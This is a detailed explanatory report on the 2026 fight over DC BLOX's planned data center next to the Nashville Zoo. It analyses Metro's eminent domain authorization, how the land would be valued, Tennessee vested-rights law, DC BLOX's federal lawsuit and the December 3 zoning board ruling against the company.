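DC BLOX made its offer in a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two parties intend to do and may or may not be binding, depending on its wording. The company would build the 10 MW building, drop the 40 MW expansion and give the zoo part of the property for future development. These terms come from the zoo's spokesperson, Leah Trice, because the Nashville Scene could not reach DC BLOX for comment. Her statement, as reported, did not include the acreage or any limits on noise or light.

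The zoo's board unanimously rejected the offer on July 23, at what The Pamphleteer's *Blocking the Blox* calls an emergency meeting. Besides citing his loyalty to the petition's signers, Schwartz said a data center this close to vulnerable species, schools and neighbors "has not been proven safe".

TechRadar's *Nashville will use 'eminent domain' to block a $700 million data center* adds that he complained of a lack of transparency. He was less concerned about decibel levels than about a constant hum reaching the animals as vibration, which the first building could cause on its own.

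The zoo still had good reasons to accept the compromise. The deal would have eliminated four-fifths of the planned capacity and given the zoo some of the land it had wanted for years. In July, the zoo couldn't count on stopping the project any other way. The zoning administrator had classified the building in the company's favor, DC BLOX argued that the new rules came too late to apply, and the Council had not yet taken its final vote on eminent domain. The zoo could also have bargained for enforceable noise limits or stormwater repairs, which it might not get if it lost in court. With so little research on data centers and animals, hardly any developer could prove that its building was safe.

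Refusing was risky, but the zoo had reasons to do it. Two days before the board met, the Council had passed the new rules and the permit pause, and had advanced the eminent domain bill. DC BLOX could not get permits until December, so the zoo had time to wait. Signing might also have weakened the zoo's zoning appeal and made it harder for the mayor to justify spending tens of millions of dollars on the site. The December 3 zoning ruling favored the zoo, but if DC BLOX overturns it, the zoo could end up next to a data center with no extra land and no promise to leave out the second building.

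### The sale

DC BLOX completed its purchase during the talks. It paid $23 million for the 23.49 acres and closed on July 17 instead of July 6 as planned, according to TechRadar. The seller, MarketStreet Enterprises, is a Nashville firm best known for developing the Gulch, a downtown neighborhood. It had bought the property in June 2015 for about $25.94 million, the Nashville Scene reported, so it lost nearly $3 million on the sale, even before inflation. The two office buildings apparently had no tenants, which may explain the low price.

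Owning the land strengthened DC BLOX's legal position somewhat. On June 25, the company had told the Planning Commission that it already had vested rights in the property. Trice objected that it had not yet bought the land. The sale resolved that objection, but not her other one, that filing for a permit isn't enough to create vested rights.

The sale also gave the city a more determined opponent. MarketStreet had already decided to sell and presumably cared mostly about the price, but DC BLOX wanted this particular site. As the owner, DC BLOX could contest a taking in court and would receive the compensation if it lost.

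In June the company's attorney, Doug Sloan, told Axios (2026) that the city was using condemnation "to interfere with a private purchase agreement". The company could no longer make that argument after it closed on the land on July 17, because the purchase was no longer pending.

DC BLOX knew when it closed on the land that Metro might take it, because the eminent domain bill had passed its first vote ten days earlier. The risk was limited, since a government has to pay for land it takes. The Pamphleteer's *The Eminent Domain Jackpot?* raised the possibility that the company could profit. If Metro paid its own 2025 tax appraisal, about $37.4 million, DC BLOX would make $14.4 million on the land, or 63 percent, before legal and design costs.

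### How Tennessee takes private land

Tennessee has delegated its power of eminent domain to its cities and counties. *Scope of the Power of Eminent Domain*, part of a manual from MTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for cities, explains that courts interpret this power narrowly and in favor of property owners. The legislature has declared that governments should use it sparingly.

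Tennessee cities mostly use one of two procedures. Under the older one, a court appoints a "jury of view" to inspect the property and value it. The newer "supplementary" procedure starts with the city's own estimate:

1. The Council authorizes the taking, and the city usually tries to negotiate a price.
2. If that fails, the city files a petition in court and deposits the amount it thinks it owes the owner, as *Tenn. Code § 29-17-902* requires. MTAS's *Deposit and Appraisal (Supplementary)* explains that this amount must rest on an appraisal of the property at its "highest and best use", roughly the most valuable use open to it.
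3. The owner gets at least 30 days' notice. Under *Tenn. Code Ann. § 29-17-104* (2026), the city may then take possession if the owner has not challenged its right to do so.
4. If the owner does challenge it, a judge must promptly decide whether the city has the right to take the land.
5. An owner who rejects the amount can have a jury set the value, according to MTAS's *Exception and Trial (Supplementary)*. The size of the deposit is irrelevant at that trial.

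The city therefore learns the full price last. Councilmember Courtney Johnston warned a committee about this the day before the final vote. Once a judge grants possession, she said, "there's no going back at that point", and a jury would probably decide the price afterward. "This is dangerous," she added, according to The Pamphleteer's *BLOXed Out & Cashing In?*

### Whether the taking would be for a public use

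Tennessee restricted eminent domain in 2006, after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kelo v. City of New London*, which let a Connecticut city take homes for private economic development. The state's definition, in *Tenn. Code § 29-17-102*, as amended in 2024, mainly lists what a public use is not:

- Parks, recreational facilities and recreational purposes.
- Private use or benefit.
- The indirect benefits of private development, such as jobs and tax revenue.

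The exceptions include land for roads and utilities, the redevelopment of blighted areas, and private use that is "merely incidental" to a public one.

Blocking an unwanted building isn't on either list. But the statute allows the government to take property only for a legitimate public use, and preventing someone else's project is not in itself a use of the land. If Metro had given no other reason, it would probably lose.

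Helping the zoo would also be a weak reason to take the land. A zoo expansion would probably count as recreational, and DC BLOX could also call it a private benefit to a nonprofit. Metro couldn't easily turn the land into a park between the zoo and its neighbors, because the exception for parks covers land acquired by the state. Even giving the zoo a corner of the site later might cause legal trouble, unless Metro could show that the transfer was incidental.

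Metro instead says it needs the space for its own use. According to The Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1489* (2026), the ordinance authorizes the city to acquire the property "for office, warehouse, training and other uses". O'Connell has said that Metro is short of offices in South Nashville, and the site already has two office buildings. Government offices are an ordinary public use, and none of the exclusions seems to cover them. DC BLOX could challenge the phrase "other uses" because it is vaguer.

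The company's best argument is that the offices are a pretext. The mayor's staff had known about the project since February but filed the bill only after more than 500,000 people had signed the zoo's petition. When O'Connell announced the bill, he said Metro had a "legitimate need" for the property and, in the next sentence, that he was "deeply concerned about the proposed use". After the final vote, he said officials were still working on a plan for the site. Sloan said in June that Metro had not identified any lawful public use.

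MTAS's *Public Use* describes a test for Tennessee courts that is fairly favorable to the city. The judge strongly presumes that the Council was right about the public use, but must stop the taking if the proposed use has no significant relationship to the public benefit. The test is mostly about what the government will do with the land, and it leaves open how much weight a judge would give to the mayor's motives.

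A federal appeals court in New York considered a similar dispute in *Brinkmann v. Town of Southold* (2024). A town had taken a family's land for a park after trying to keep them from building a hardware store there. The court ruled 2–1 for the town and declined to examine its motives because a park was a genuine public use. The decision doesn't bind Tennessee courts, and Tennessee's stricter statute would probably have barred taking land for a park. But if a Tennessee judge reasoned the same way, O'Connell's wish to stop the data center would not matter as long as the plan for offices was real.

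Metro could support its case with a study of its office needs or a list of departments that would move in. The most convincing document would be one written before DC BLOX announced the project in May 2026, because nobody could say the city had written it to stop the data center.

### The vote

The bill passed its first reading by voice vote on July 7 and its second on July 21 by 27 to 3, with five abstentions. The final vote was 27 to 5, with eight members absent. It came at the end of a meeting that began on August 4 and ran past midnight, so some reports date it August 4 and others August 5. TechRadar called the bill the most aggressive move yet by an American city against a data center.

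Ginny Welsch and Joy Styles voted no on both readings. Jeff Eslick, Joy Smith Kimbrough and Brandon Taylor also voted no in August, although Taylor had voted yes two weeks earlier. Johnston went from abstaining to voting yes, despite her warning.

Welsch's objection, that governments should condemn only land they specifically need, is hard to answer here because a city can rent or buy offices in many places. The mayor's supporters would have to show why South Nashville, and this property in particular, was worth a court fight. Russ Bradford, another Council member, argued that owning the site would be worth the price because Metro spends millions of dollars a year on rent.

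Other members worried that they were giving the mayor a blank check. Quin Evans Segall pointed out that state law keeps condemnation appraisals out of the public record. The Council adopted her amendment, which requires the administration to show members an appraisal and wait at least three weeks after the vote before going ahead. The Pamphleteer reported that several members supported the bill only because they expected to have another say before the city took the land.

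That second chance may be weaker than they thought. In *Metro Council approves eminent domain to acquire land near Nashville Zoo*, the television reporter Tony Sloan quotes Johnston as saying that the authorization put the matter "out of our hands". WPLN reported that the Council could still revoke the authorization. But if revoking it requires a new ordinance with the usual three readings, at meetings two weeks apart, the process would take at least four weeks from first reading to last, while the administration has to wait only three.

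### What the land would cost

Metro would owe DC BLOX "just compensation", which the Nashville Scene explains as fair market value, the highest price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. The available figures for this property differ widely.

| Measure | Amount | Compared with DC BLOX's price |
|---|---|---|
| MarketStreet's purchase, 2015 | $25.94 million | 13 percent higher |
| Metro's tax appraisal, 2025 | $37.4 million | 63 percent higher |
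| DC BLOX's purchase, July 2026 | $23 million | – |

Johnston told the Council that the appraisal, $37,400,600, was the minimum the city would pay. Evans Segall also called it "the floor under state law", though she didn't name a statute in the remarks The Pamphleteer quoted. The Pamphleteer had cautioned in July that fair market value may differ from the tax appraisal or the purchase price. Metro's best evidence for a lower price would be the July sale, in which an informed buyer and seller had just agreed on $23 million, but that evidence would be of little use if state law does set a floor.

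Axios (2026) expected DC BLOX to argue that the land was worth much more than it had paid. In an earlier case, when Metro took land for the Music City Center, its downtown convention center, the owner, Tower Investments, went to court and won more than twice what the city had offered, according to Axios' *Metro in negotiations to purchase land for East Bank Boulevard* (2026). If Metro offered the appraised value this time and a jury doubled it, Metro would pay about $75 million.

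The zoning dispute could also affect the price the city would pay for the land. When the government takes property, an appraiser has to consider the uses to which it could legally be put. If the July rules apply to DC BLOX, as the zoning board decided in December, those uses don't include a data center, and the land is worth only what someone would pay for an office park or a warehouse site. DC BLOX would probably argue that the city should not pay less because of rules it passed while it was trying to take the land.

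Neither the ordinance's title nor the main reports of the vote identify a funding source. O'Connell said only that he was working with Metro's finance and general services departments to plan for the site. The city would need the money early, because the supplementary procedure requires it to deposit its estimate when it files the petition.

Bradford's savings are plausible but unproven. If Metro borrowed $37.4 million at 4 percent, for example, it would pay about $1.5 million a year in interest, plus the cost of renovating and maintaining the buildings. To break even, it would need to move enough staff there to give up a lot of rented space. Metro would also lose the property tax that a private owner pays.

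### Since August

The ordinance allows Metro to buy the land but doesn't require it to. Reports differ on whether price talks had begun by the time of the vote. Johnston said she thought negotiation was "sort of ongoing", while the mayor's office told TechRadar it had not started. The mayor's office was in a better position to know, and Johnston may have been thinking of the earlier talks about the project's size.

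The three-week wait ended in late August, but no available report or record shows that Metro has since filed a petition to take the land. The Nashville Focal's *DC BLOX Faces Federal Court Deadline as Nashville's Eminent Domain Threat Looms* (2026), published on December 8, describes the city as still deciding whether to proceed. The Focal is a small local outlet, so a search of the Davidson County court files would be more conclusive.

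After the zoning ruling, O'Connell told reporters that Metro was "still … very interested in the property in question" and was waiting to see what DC BLOX would do. This continued interest supports his claim that the city wants the land for its own use, since the ruling had made a purchase less necessary for stopping the data center. But Metro could also be keeping the option open in case DC BLOX wins on appeal.

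## The lawsuit and zoning appeal over which rules apply

Metro can take the land no matter when DC BLOX applied for its permits, but the filing date affects which zoning rules apply. In Tennessee, a developer that files early enough may build under the rules in force when it files, even if the city changes them soon afterward. Hargis, the zoning administrator, decided that DC BLOX had filed early enough. The zoo and Councilmember Courtney Johnston disagreed, and the Board of Zoning Appeals sided with them on December 3, 2026. By then, the company had sued Metro in federal court over the permit pause, arguing in part that it had filed early enough to build under the old rules.

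### Which filings protect a project

Under a court decision known as *Howe Realty*, a Tennessee city could change its zoning and cancel a permit it had already issued, unless the owner had finished a substantial part of the construction. The Vested Property Rights Act of 2014 ended this. According to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, the act entitles developers to build under the rules in force when a city issues a building permit or approves a development plan. But a city could still change the rules before it approved an application, and approval often took a long time.

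The Tennessee General Assembly tried to close this gap with *House Bill 1326* (2025), which took effect on July 1, 2025. A developer now gains a vested right when it submits its filing, instead of when the city approves it. The filing can be a preliminary development plan, a final plan if the city requires no preliminary one, or a building permit application if the building needs no prior plan. DC BLOX's project seems to fall into the last category.

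Zoning that permits a project doesn't by itself give the developer a vested right. In *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al*, Judge Usman wrote that a trial court had misapplied the 2014 act when it found that two Nashville zoning ordinances gave developers vested rights. The DC BLOX project page describes the Grassmere Park site as "permitted for data center use". Even if that was true under the old code, the company still needed a qualifying application to keep the old code in force for its project.

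An earlier Nashville dispute led to another law that helps DC BLOX. In *Harding Academy v. Metropolitan Government* (2007), the Tennessee Supreme Court described the "pending ordinance doctrine", under which a city can judge an application by a zoning change it is still working on. The legislature rejected the doctrine, declaring in the Tennessee Code's *Legislative intent* that owners should expect a city to judge a permit application "on the law in effect at the time of application". Without this law, Metro could have argued that Rollin Horton's data center bill, pending since May 26, applied to anything DC BLOX filed in June.

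In early July, the Nashville Scene reported the argument of the zoo's spokesperson, Leah Trice, that a developer's rights vest only when the city approves a plan or permit, not when the developer applies. Her argument relied on the older version of the vesting law, which applied until June 30, 2025.

Her argument may still be viable, though, because the 2025 bill uses two different dates for building permits. The developer gains its vested right on the day it submits the application, but the rules that apply are those in force on "the date of approval of a building permit". For development plans, the bill uses the submission date for both. Legilist's *SB 1313* (2025), a summary of the Senate version, contains the same mismatch. Read literally, the bill would give DC BLOX a vested right from the summer of 2026, but only to the rules in force when Metro issued its building permit. If Metro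 had not issued the permit by July 21, the new rules would apply.

A court would probably hesitate to read the law that way, because the right would then give almost no protection between filing and approval, the period the legislature wanted to cover. Local government advisers don't read it that way either. *Vested Property Rights* (2025), their guide to the change, lists the date of submission as the effective date for building permits. It is unclear whether anyone raised the point before the board.

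### How complete the filing must be

Under the 2025 law, a developer's filing protects a project only if it "substantially" complies with local development rules. A companion law from the same year, as summarized by BillTrack50, defines the submission date as the day the developer files a complete application.

Each city is supposed to define substantial compliance. *Defining "Substantial Compliance" for the Purposes of Tennessee Code Annotated § 13-3-413* (O'Hara, 2025) offers a sample definition. The applicant must include every document on the city's checklist and any supporting material the city requires, such as drainage reports and letters from utilities. The definition allows minor or technical errors, but not gaps that prevent city staff from reviewing the project properly.

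Knoxville-Knox County Planning's *Vesting* (2025), a draft for Knoxville's code, requires an application to be complete, to need no variance (permission to depart from a rule) and to propose nothing that the zoning code prohibits. It leaves the decision to the zoning administrator and lets anyone harmed by it appeal, which is roughly what happened in Nashville.

Where a city has adopted no definition, a looser standard applies, and rights vest when the developer submits "any plan, plat, drawing, or sketch" that closely resembles the development plans described in the law. The Tennessee Code's *Power of municipal planning commission to promulgate provisions for development* (2019) requires a final plan to describe "with reasonable certainty" the type and intensity of use on a particular property. The plan should normally show the site's boundaries, the position and size of the buildings, and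 the water, sewer and road connections. A sketch that doesn't show what the owner wants to build, or how utilities and roads would serve it, is not enough for rights to vest.

News accounts of the zoo dispute don't mention a Metro definition. If Metro had none, DC BLOX had an easier test to meet, but under a definition like O'Hara's, a single missing study could have left the company without protection. A city can't easily add a definition in the middle of a dispute. MTAS's *Adoption of Local Ordinances* explains that a definition that amends the zoning code must be an ordinance. In Nashville, the Council must vote on an ordinance three times.

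### How long protection lasts, and its limits

A vested right lasts three years from submission. The developer gets two more years if it obtains the remaining approvals and starts preparing the site within the first three. If construction begins in time, the old rules continue to apply until the developer finishes, up to a total of ten years.

This time doesn't run during a moratorium or, under the companion law, while a lawsuit challenging a permit is pending. If DC BLOX's right began on July 17, 2026, for example, the Council's pause alone would move the end of the first period from July to late November 2029.

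When a project is built in phases, the rules in force when the developer submits the plan for the first phase also govern later phases, for up to 15 years. Axios reported in June that the initial application described a 69,000-square-foot building but also indicated plans to expand. DC BLOX could claim the old rules for the 40 MW building as well as the 10 MW one if that application counted as a plan for a phased development. If it counted only as a building permit application, the company would have to apply for the second building under the new rules.

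Even a valid vested right has exceptions. MTAS's *Development Standards Enforcement* lists the cases in which a city may enforce newer rules anyway:

- The owner or applicant agrees in writing.
- The city finds in writing that the project seriously threatens public health, safety or welfare, and that the developer can't remove the threat within a reasonable time.
- The city finds an equally serious hazard on or near the site that the plans did not identify.
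- State or federal law requires the newer rule.

The second exception looks the most promising for Metro, but it would be hard to use. The zoo is mainly concerned about the welfare of its animals, not the public's, and DC BLOX could address most noise complaints with quieter machines or higher walls. There is no sign that Metro made such a finding.

A city can also end a vested right if the developer knowingly misrepresented something important to get its permit. Nobody involved has publicly accused DC BLOX of this. The statute doesn't affect eminent domain, so Metro could still take the land even if the owner's rights had fully vested.

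Trice's other objection, that DC BLOX did not yet own the land when it claimed to be vested, has little support in the statute. An applicant can be "a landowner or developer", and the right attaches to the property, so it passes to whoever buys the land.

### What DC BLOX filed, and when

News reports give different dates for DC BLOX's permit applications. Axios wrote on June 9 that the company had applied for some city permits and that the applications had "sparked the backlash". The zoo's petition was already collecting signatures on June 4, so the first applications must be at least that old. In early July, WPLN reported that the company had filed for a building permit "a few weeks ago". Focal News says the company filed its permits in July.

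These accounts may all be partly right. A large building needs several permits, such as those for demolition, grading and construction, and developers often apply for them at different times. The July date probably refers to the construction floor plans, which Hargis received on July 17, the day DC BLOX closed on the land.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Could it protect the project? |
|---|---|---|
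| March | DC BLOX discusses the general concept with Hargis | No, because a conversation is not a filing |
| By June 4 | The company applies for its first permits | Only if they included a qualifying plan or building permit |
| Probably mid-June | It applies for a building permit | Yes, if the application was complete enough |
| July 17 | It submits construction floor plans | Yes, if these completed the application |
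| July 21 | The Council passes the new rules | – |

Reports also seem to conflict over what Metro had approved. News Channel 5's *Nashville residents rally against data centers while Metro Council weighs a moratorium* describes the zoo's appeal as an attempt to overturn "permits already approved". A few weeks later, Trice said most of the permits had not been approved. Metro may have approved a few early ones, such as a zoning or grading permit, while still reviewing the rest.

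The new rules came after every date in the table, so the zoo and Johnston could not win just by arguing for the latest date. They needed to show that the application was still incomplete after July 17 or that it didn't comply with the old code. July 17 was only four days before the Council's vote, so if the floor plans were an essential part of the application, DC BLOX nearly missed its chance to qualify under the old code.

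DC BLOX may have hurried to submit its documents before the Council acted on Horton's bill, which had been public since May and whose June hearings the company's representatives attended. But the company had announced the project before Horton filed the bill, and it could easily have submitted the same documents in the same order if no new rules had been pending.

### Office, warehouse or telecommunications facility

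In June, Johnston and the zoo were mainly disputing the office classification. The zoo announced its appeal on June 9. Its land use attorney, a former director of Metro's codes department, filed the appeal.

CoStar News describes the zoo's appeal as a challenge to the rezoning of the land from office to industrial. This is probably a misunderstanding, because a rezoning would have needed three Council votes and other accounts describe a dispute over how Hargis classified the building.

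Johnston's preferred category, telecommunications facilities, is plausible if the building is the connectivity hub that DC BLOX describes, because such a hub has more in common with a telephone exchange than with an office. A different category might have brought extra conditions or ruled out the site altogether, but Axios doesn't explain which in its account of her challenge.

The industry site Baxtel reports that Hargis's amended classification was a warehouse with incidental office space. The change made no practical difference to DC BLOX because the zone allowed both uses.

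In his November 10 letter to the board, Hargis also wrote that the new rules could not apply because Tennessee law requires the city to review a permit application under the rules in effect when the developer filed it. The new data center category would have fit the project better, but in his view the city had created it too late.

By then, the project's zoning category mattered less than it had in June. If the board had only moved the project to another category in the old code, that code would still have applied, and Hargis would have had to check the building against different conditions. The opponents needed the board to reject the vested right to build under the old code so that the new rules, which ban data centers so close to a zoo, would apply.

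The label still mattered because a filing protects a project only if it substantially complies with local rules, including the zoning code's list of permitted uses. If a data center was not an office, a warehouse or any other use allowed in that zone, an application to build one there did not comply and could not protect the project. The company's case therefore depended first on Hargis's classification, and the opponents had good reason to keep attacking it.

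### Whether the application was complete

Johnston also argued that DC BLOX had filed too little. She told Focal News that under Hargis's reasoning, developers "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper", call it a site plan and claim vested rights from that date. She called this nonsensical and said state law did not support it.

She is right that a drawing of a snowman wouldn't qualify, since even the loosest version of the law requires a drawing to resemble a real development plan. But that doesn't mean DC BLOX's application was inadequate, and the public evidence on that is mixed.

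Hargis's change of mind probably helps the opponents most. He treated the project as an office from March until he saw the floor plans in July. If the zoning administrator could not tell from the earlier documents that the building would mostly hold computers, those documents arguably did not describe its use with reasonable certainty. DC BLOX could reply that everyone knew it was a data center, since it had announced one in May, and that only the label was in doubt. The opponents' argument is also weak against the July 17 plans, which evidently gave Hargis enough information to choose a new category.

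The permit file also lacked documents to support the noise review. That would have made the application incomplete only if Metro's checklist required a sound study, and the old code may not have required one.

Metro's codes department, however, had said that the application was complete, according to Focal News's hearing preview. Hargis, whose job includes reviewing such applications, also concluded that it was protected. Reporters were able to learn the floor areas, the number of stories and the size of the substation from the file. This evidence makes the comparison with a snowman unfair, but it doesn't prove that every required document was there.

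Johnston's worry about future projects is more persuasive. If an application with little detail could lock in the old rules for three years, any developer would rush to file one after hearing about a new bill. But a city could also call an application incomplete over a trivial omission and use the delay to change the rules, which would bring back the problem the legislature meant to solve in 2025. A published checklist of what developers must submit, as O'Hara recommends, would reduce both risks.

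### The federal lawsuit

DC BLOX took its case to federal court in August 2026, and the suit became public on August 12. According to Techstrong IT, the company challenged both the moratorium and the new regulations on three grounds:

- **Vested rights:** DC BLOX had filed before the rules changed, so state law entitled it to the old ones.
- **Due process:** Metro had interfered with its property rights in a way the US Constitution forbids.
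- **Equal protection:** Metro had treated another pending data center application differently.

Capital Analytics Associates, a business publisher, adds that the company relied on the zoning administrator's finding that the existing zoning allowed its data center. The company also accused Metro of freezing its permits while processing those for the other data center, and called the moratorium "a targeted attack".

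The first two claims overlap. To win on due process, a company generally has to show that the city interfered with a property right it held, and a vested right would qualify. The equal protection claim depends less on vested rights, because even a developer without them can object to being singled out for no good reason. DC BLOX would have to show that the other project was in a similar position, and Metro might answer that the other project was further along or already had its main permits. The pause looks neutral because it formally applied to the whole county, but Johnston, who sponsored it, represents the zoo's district, and the zoo said openly that it wanted the time to find a way to stop the project.

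Under the Tennessee Code, a vested right blocks any zoning action that would "prevent, diminish, or otherwise delay" the project. DC BLOX could argue that a moratorium does this. But the next paragraph of the same section pauses the vesting period during a moratorium, which would be unnecessary if moratoriums could never delay vested projects. This supports the view of Metro's lawyers that the moratorium could delay such a project but not take away its right to the old rules.

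A federal court had "largely dismissed" DC BLOX's suit by October 7, according to Akers in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Timing may have contributed to the dismissal. The pause had less than two months left, and the board had not yet decided whether DC BLOX had vested rights. Federal judges are often reluctant to decide a zoning dispute before local officials have reached a final decision.

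"Largely" suggests that part of the case survived, and it was still active two months later. Focal News reported that a federal judge would hear DC BLOX's appeal of the dismissal on December 1. This was probably not an appeal in the usual sense, because appeals from a federal trial court go to a panel of judges, usually three, and rarely reach a hearing within eight weeks. The company may instead have asked the trial judge to reconsider, or the hearing may have concerned the remaining claims.

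That hearing does not seem to have ended the case. The Nashville Focal reported that DC BLOX faced another filing deadline on December 7 and still had to decide whether to pursue its federal claims. The hearing fell on the last day of the pause, so an order lifting it would have been of little use. But the company could still want a ruling on the new regulations, or money for the months it lost.

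### The December 3 ruling

Two days later, at 1 p.m. on a Thursday, the board was due to hear Johnston's appeal as case 2026-115 and the zoo's as case 2026-116. Opponents of the data center came to protest. In June, Axios had expected the board to hear Johnston's case later that summer. By now, almost six months had passed since the zoo announced its appeal. The delay probably did the opponents little harm, since the pause had frozen the permits for most of that time.

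According to *Zoo-Area Data Center Faces Setback* (Elliott, 2026), both appeals challenged Hargis's finding that the zoning rules in effect at the time allowed the data center. They also disputed the project's listing as a warehouse on the board's agenda. DC BLOX argued that its applications already had legal protection when the Council acted. It also pointed to the industrial zoning and to the offices and small data center that had previously operated on the site. Those earlier uses do not affect whether the company's application was complete.

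The board ruled for the opponents and held DC BLOX to the new data center regulations, Elliott reported. Besides correcting the project's classification, the board must have rejected Hargis's conclusion that the company had a vested right to the old code, because otherwise the July rules would not apply.

The ruling could rest on several grounds. The board may have found that the application was incomplete when the new rules took effect. It may have decided that a data center did not count as a warehouse under the old code, so the application did not comply with it. Or it may have read the vesting law differently from Hargis, for example by tying protection to the approval of a building permit. All three would stop the project, but some would be easier to defend in court than others.

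The decision was about whether the developer filed the right papers in time, and it made no finding that the data center would harm the animals. The public campaign had centered on noise and breeding, which have little to do with that legal question.

Mayor Freddie O'Connell praised the board members for diligently following the law, according to The Nashville Focal. His praise implies that Hargis, who works for the same government, got the law wrong. The zoo celebrated the ruling, and DC BLOX said only that it was evaluating its options.

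### How a court would review the ruling

DC BLOX can petition a Davidson County court for a writ of certiorari within 60 days of the entry of the board's order. If the board issued a written order after the hearing, the deadline would fall later than February 1, 2027. Courts enforce this deadline strictly, so a late petition would probably fail however good its arguments were.

Developers have used this route in similar disputes. The Court of Appeals of Tennessee (2012) heard a case from Nolensville, a town south of Nashville, where the planning commission wanted CK Development to build the roads in a new phase of its subdivision to 2007 standards. The developer claimed a vested right to the 2003 standards and petitioned for certiorari in the county's Chancery Court. The trial judge agreed with the developer, and the town appealed. The case predates the 2014 act, so it offers little guidance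 on how a court would apply the current law, but it shows that a developer can win this kind of argument before a judge.

Whether the board's decision could be overturned would depend heavily on its reasons. If it found that DC BLOX had left out required documents, that would be mainly a finding of fact. To overturn it, DC BLOX would need to show that the board had essentially no evidence, and the codes department's statement that the application was complete would not be enough.

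The company's chances would be better if the board relied on its own reading of the vesting law. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and a board that misreads one has acted illegally. The 2025 amendment was only about a year old when DC BLOX filed, so few if any courts have interpreted its language on building permits. DC BLOX could cite the legislature's declaration that cities should judge applications by the law in force when the owner applies, while the opponents could cite the requirement of a complete application and perhaps the odd wording on the date of approval.

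A ruling based on the warehouse label would probably fall somewhere in between. Nobody seriously disputes the facts about what the building would contain, but the meaning of "warehouse" in the old code is a question of law. Courts in zoning cases often give some weight to local officials' reading of their own code, but here the zoning administrator and the board disagree.

DC BLOX might also argue that the board took too long, but that argument is unlikely to succeed. The 2025 law gives boards of zoning appeals 120 days to decide certain appeals, and treats an application as approved if they miss the deadline. The December hearing came 177 days after the zoo announced its appeal, but the deadline applies to special exceptions and questions about the zoning map, not to disputes over how an official classified a building.

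A court case would also put Metro in an awkward position. Its lawyers would have to defend the board's decision, while the best witness for the other side would be Metro's own zoning administrator, who put his view in writing three weeks before the hearing. Metro could instead challenge the board's decision, as it had the right to do after the board overruled Hargis in 2022, but it almost certainly won't because the mayor and most of the Council are on the zoo's side.

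If DC BLOX wins, the judge may send the case back to the board instead of ordering Metro to issue the permits. The board could then reach the same result for better reasons, and the company would have to go to court again. The board's existing ruling may also affect the federal suit. It gives the federal judge the final local decision that was missing in October, but it removes the zoning administrator's favorable finding, which was one of the company's main supports.
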